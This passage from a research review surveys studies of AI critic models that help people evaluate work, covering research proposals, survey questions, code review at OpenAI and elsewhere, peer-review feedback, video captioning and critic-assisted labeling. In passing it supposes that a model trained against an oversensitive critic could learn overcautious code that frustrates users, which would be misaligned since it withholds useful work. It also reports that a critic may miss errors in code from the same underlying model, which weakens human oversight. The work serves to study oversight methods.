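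An evaluator usually has one plan to assess, with no corrected copy beside it, and every model did worse under those conditions. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Real plans can also have several weaknesses that interact. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. This avoids planting flaws but brings back the problem that reviewers can be wrong.

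### Finding misunderstandings in a survey

Model-written critiques did better in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study of surveys and behavioral experiments. Its tool has a language model play 50 participants with different backgrounds. Each simulated participant reasons through the draft questions, and a critic reads this reasoning for signs that people might understand a question differently. The tool's critiques were of significantly higher quality than those gathered from human pilot studies and raised more new issues, for a similar or smaller budget. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful and time-saving.

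One draft question asked people how often they had encountered online content made with AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "rarely", because they might not recognize it. Another, who knew a lot, answered "often". The answers therefore depended on how well people could recognize AI content as well as how much of it they saw. The suggested revision asked about content that people believed was made with AI.

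This task requires much less of the critic than the other two.

| | What the model has to do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Predict which proposal experts consider better overall | Confident opinions of experienced researchers |
| Ebadian and colleagues | Decide which of two nearly identical plans is sounder | A planted flaw |
| Hazra and colleagues | Suggest problems worth fixing in one draft | Quality and novelty of the critiques |

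The survey tool doesn't need to weigh problems against each other, because the researcher decides which suggestions to use. Simulated participants don't need to resemble real ones either, since a question that can be read in four incompatible ways needs rewriting whoever notices the problem. But a proposal's value depends on how all its strengths and weaknesses add up, so a model can list several true points and still choose the wrong proposal.

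The human critiques were also easier to beat because they came from pilot participants, who answer a draft survey and may mention what confused them, but are not experts reviewing its method. Better critiques than theirs can improve a draft without ensuring that the revised version is sound, since both the pilot participants and the simulated ones may miss a serious flaw.

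## Critics in code review and data labeling, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its RLHF data labeling. It does not appear to have since published any results, such as how many labelers used a critic or whether their ratings improved. The critic that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 was for programmers, who use it to check a code change before adding it to a real project.

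That critic is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change to OpenAI's own code. Use on this scale shows whether people act on a critic's comments, but it is a weaker test of accuracy because nobody knows in advance which bugs a real change contains.

### Why OpenAI chose fewer comments

CriticGPT had a setting for how many comments to make, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which value was best. For working programmers, Trębacz and colleagues chose to have few false alarms even if the critic then missed some bugs. They reasoned that people bypass a tool that is slow or often wrong, however good it is at finding bugs. By their reckoning, a comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

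*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A comment that would save only 12 minutes must be right about 93% of the time. One that would save less than 10 minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right, which is why Trębacz and colleagues warn against correct comments on trivial matters such as a typo in someone's research notes.

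Checking a comment can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the project, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on old code seemed wrong until an hour of close study showed that it was right. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the critic's comments also found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they had not written the code and did not maintain it. Evaluators who label training data are usually in the same position.

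When OpenAI trains models to write code, it wants the opposite balance, with automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible and less concern about false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one critic for both purposes. A model trained to satisfy an oversensitive critic might learn to write overcautious code, which would frustrate users.

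The critic also did better with access to more information. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Once it could search the whole project and run the code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved its reviews further.

### How often programmers act on comments

At OpenAI, programmers respond to 52.7% of the critic's comments by changing the code, often with help from Codex. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. These are good signs that the comments are useful, but they do not measure accuracy, because a programmer may make a harmless change just to address a comment or leave a real bug for later.

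OpenAI has also seen fewer changes that needed a bug fix after programmers merged them into the project. That is closer to the result that matters, although Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for it and other improvements could have contributed to the drop. They also warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz said people were already beginning to rely on the critic in this way.

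Another risk is that when the same underlying model writes and reviews code, it may overlook its own mistakes. The critic commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the critic was similarly effective on both. But when they tested it on problems that people had already confirmed, it found a larger share of the ones in human-written code, and its results on Codex's code worsened faster as its computing time was reduced. Such a test also leaves out any bug that both the critic and the programmers missed.

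*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI tools made on 341 public Python projects. The study counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked the discussion as resolved.

| Tool | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

The ranking does not show which tool finds the most bugs. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned code that did not work properly, compared with 18% for Copilot. Copilot's were more often about documentation or a different way of writing the code, which may be easier to accept. People can also resolve a comment without changing anything.

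An unresolved comment may still be correct. Most of the 15,652 unresolved comments received no reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which someone had replied, and in 114 of them the programmer had accepted the suggestion without marking it as resolved. In 112, the code was intentional, though the code alone did not show this. In one of these, a programmer explained that the team had discussed the matter and wanted the program to stop with an error. In 67, the suggestion was incorrect. For example, one tool warned that a change had removed some setup steps and would break the build, but the steps had never existed.

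Comments that included a ready-made edit were the most likely to be resolved, and long or complex comments were less likely. This fits OpenAI's concern about the effort of checking, but it may also mean that people accept whatever they can apply with one click.

### Experiments with professional reviewers

Testing whether a critic improves code review requires code with known problems and some reviewers who work without help. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran such a test with 29 developers, who had a median of 10 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed six small programs, each available in Java and Python, into which the researchers had inserted 48 problems, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation.

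The study compared three conditions, each with 24 reviews covering the same programs. In the first, developers started from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4. In the third, which simulated a perfect critic, they received a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic.

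| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Median time (minutes) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who were given ChatGPT's reviews reported about four more problems per program, but they found no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the extra ones that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for the extra ones from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews therefore mostly added minor complaints. ChatGPT also missed some of the planted bugs, including a severe one in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

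Developers also tended to look where ChatGPT had pointed. Its reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from them finished with about 50%. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, the two together would have found roughly 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). Developers and ChatGPT may have tended to miss the same problems, which would lower that figure. But reviewers who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from each other, which suggests that the supplied review narrowed the search.

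The difference in time was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, so it cannot rule out a modest time saving. But even developers given the perfect review showed no sign of saving time. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote all their comments themselves. Developers given the perfect review could not know that every comment was right, and had to understand each one and check it against the code.

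Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code first and look at the automatic review afterward. That would keep the two searches separate and might catch more problems, but it would not save time.

*DeputyDev* (2025) describes a much larger trial, with over 200 engineers at Tata 1mg, an Indian health company. Reviews in this trial did take significantly less time with a critic, both per change and per line of code. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives reductions of 23% per change and 40% per line for what appears to be the same trial.

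These results seem to measure something different from Tufano's, so they do not contradict them. Before the trial, a change at the company waited an average of 73 hours for someone to pick it up and then spent 82 hours in review. Nobody works on one review for 82 hours, so most of that time must be waiting. A critic that comments immediately lets the author fix obvious problems before a colleague looks at the code, which could shorten the wait by many hours without saving the colleague much work. That would help a company that wants to release software sooner, but a developer that pays evaluators by the hour would gain little.

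The amount of code that needs review has been growing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual programmers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all risen several times faster than those gains. These trends don't test how well critics work, but they show why companies want help with reviews even if each review takes as long as before.

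### Feedback to reviewers of scientific papers

Conference peer reviewers are expert evaluators who face some of the same pressure. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) ran a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, at about 50 cents per review.

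The system critiqued the review and did not suggest new flaws in the paper. It prompted reviewers to make vague objections specific, directed them to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. After the feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors never saw it.

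| | Not selected | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' replies (words) | 807 | 855 |
| Acceptance rate | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Being selected for feedback therefore lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words. Thakkar and colleagues also report an average increase of 80 words among reviewers who chose to update their reviews after feedback. But these reviewers may have been more conscientious to begin with, and reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update. The 14-word figure is the better estimate of the system's effect, though it is slightly low because some selected reviews never received feedback.

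The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, in all 100 cases the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted only about 18% of suggestions.

The differences in acceptance rates and in how much reviewers' average scores changed were not statistically significant. Feedback can still improve a review without changing its verdict, by helping the reviewer explain it more clearly. But nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so the trial cannot show whether reviewers judged them more accurately. The system was also limited in how much it could improve accuracy, because it rarely pointed out misunderstandings. It had to be certain of the error and quote the paper as proof. Reviewers had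 to read three or four comments and then revise their text, so the feedback probably added to their work.

### People as critics and a model as editor

In the studies described so far, a model writes the critique and a person decides what to do with it. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, reversed these roles to caption short videos in detail. A model drafts a caption, a trained person writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the caption. The person can then correct the critique and have the model try again, though one round was enough for 95% of captions.

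One model-written draft caption described an aircraft flying from left to right and producing a large cloud behind it. The annotator wrote that the aircraft was flying from right to left and that the cloud had already been there, and the model corrected the caption. Current models write fluently but often make mistakes like these about direction and position, so it makes sense to have a model write the captions and a person check them.

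Captioning a video took 15 minutes, the same time untrained crowdworkers took to write captions from scratch in a pilot study. But the finished captions averaged 405 words, compared with 110 for the crowdworkers' captions. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave the crowdworkers' captions 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the finished captions 5.0. The raters came from the project's own team, and the captions had already passed that team's checks, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The comparison with crowdworkers also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of skill, since trained people might have written better captions from scratch too. In a separate user study, Cen and colleagues found the method more accurate and efficient than having people edit a model's captions directly.

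The 15-minute figure leaves out much of the cost. People first labeled details such as camera angle and movement on a separate platform, for the model to use in its draft. New annotators usually needed one and a half to three months of paid training, which was the largest single expense. The project selected about 20 people to write critiques and about eight to check them from more than 600 applicants. Base pay per video was $3 for the annotator and $1.50 to $3.50 for the checker.

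No study has compared the two arrangements on the same task. In Saunders and colleagues' trials with summaries and Tufano and colleagues' trials with code, people who received a model's critique also took about as long as people without one, or longer, and produced more. The main difference is who has to notice the mistakes. With people as critics, an error stays in the caption unless a person sees it, so the method suits tasks that people judge better than models. It does not help with work that people find too hard to check, which was the original reason for building model critics. Cen and colleagues suggest giving their annotators a critic model as well.

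### Whether assisted labels train better models

Even if a critic helps people find more flaws, the resulting labels may not produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether they do, and there still seems to be no published experiment comparing a model trained on labels made with a critic's help to one trained on labels made without it.

The closest is a smaller experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same people label three sets of comparisons under different conditions, trained a reward model on each set, and measured how well it agreed with the correct choices on standard benchmarks. All three models started from a reward model that scored 71.0.

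| What people had when they labeled | Score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus a model's notes on how to judge them | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, other models and strict rules for checking | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The model's notes listed the qualities a good answer should have and gave guidelines for that particular comparison. They did not point out flaws in either answer, so they were not critiques. Before the labeling began, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the three sets and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain with the notes was only 0.7 points, which could easily come from differences between the sets.

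The full procedure added 2.8 points over unaided labeling, a gain that is harder to dismiss. It required people to look up factual claims and have a model run any code in the answers. This is the best evidence so far that helping evaluators can improve a trained model. But the procedure combined several kinds of help, so the gain could have come mostly from the search engine, the running of code or the stricter rules rather than from the models' opinions. The rules also required people to make the final decision themselves instead of leaving it to a model. When Liu and colleagues let models filter the data with no human involvement, the score rose by only 0.1.

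The comparison also covers only reward models. Training with a reward model that scores higher on standard tests does not always produce a better chatbot, and Liu and colleagues warn against relying on any single test.

Cen and colleagues studied how much the quality of critiques matters when a model learns from them. They trained the same open model, Qwen3-VL, on several versions of their data. One version used the human critiques, and others used critiques that the team had deliberately damaged or that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. They measured how closely the model's captions matched the reference captions and how often it could tell a corrected caption from the faulty draft.

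| Critiques in the training data | Match with reference captions | Corrected caption chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human, after a second person's check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, before the check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Human, with the suggested fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Human, with a needed correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Human, with a false point put in | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

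Guessing would choose the corrected caption 50% of the time, so a model trained on critiques with false points did no better than chance. McAleese and colleagues left open whether missed bugs or hallucinated ones do more damage in training. Here, false points did somewhat more damage than missing ones. But the researchers often created the false points by replacing true ones, so those critiques were incomplete as well as wrong.

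Gemini's critiques also did much worse than human ones. The test somewhat favors the human critiques, since the reference captions came from the same annotators. Nobody corrected Gemini's critiques in this comparison, so it does not show how they would have worked as an aid to people. In *EnGRICH* (2026), human critiques likewise improved reward models that write out their reasoning. Performance kept rising as the number of comparisons with a human critique grew from none to 12,000 out of 60,000. Both results support collecting critiques from people, the work that critic models were meant to reduce.

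McAleese and colleagues had also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. In Tufano's experiment, the developers converged on the lines that ChatGPT had picked out, which shows how such biases could begin.

Participants in a study by Schroeder and colleagues tended to adopt a model's suggested labels. When the researchers graded the same model against those labels, its score in some categories was as much as 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they graded it against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The score was higher because the suggestions had moved the labels closer to the model's own answers. A developer that used the same critic to help label both its training data and its test data could therefore see scores rise without knowing whether the model had improved.
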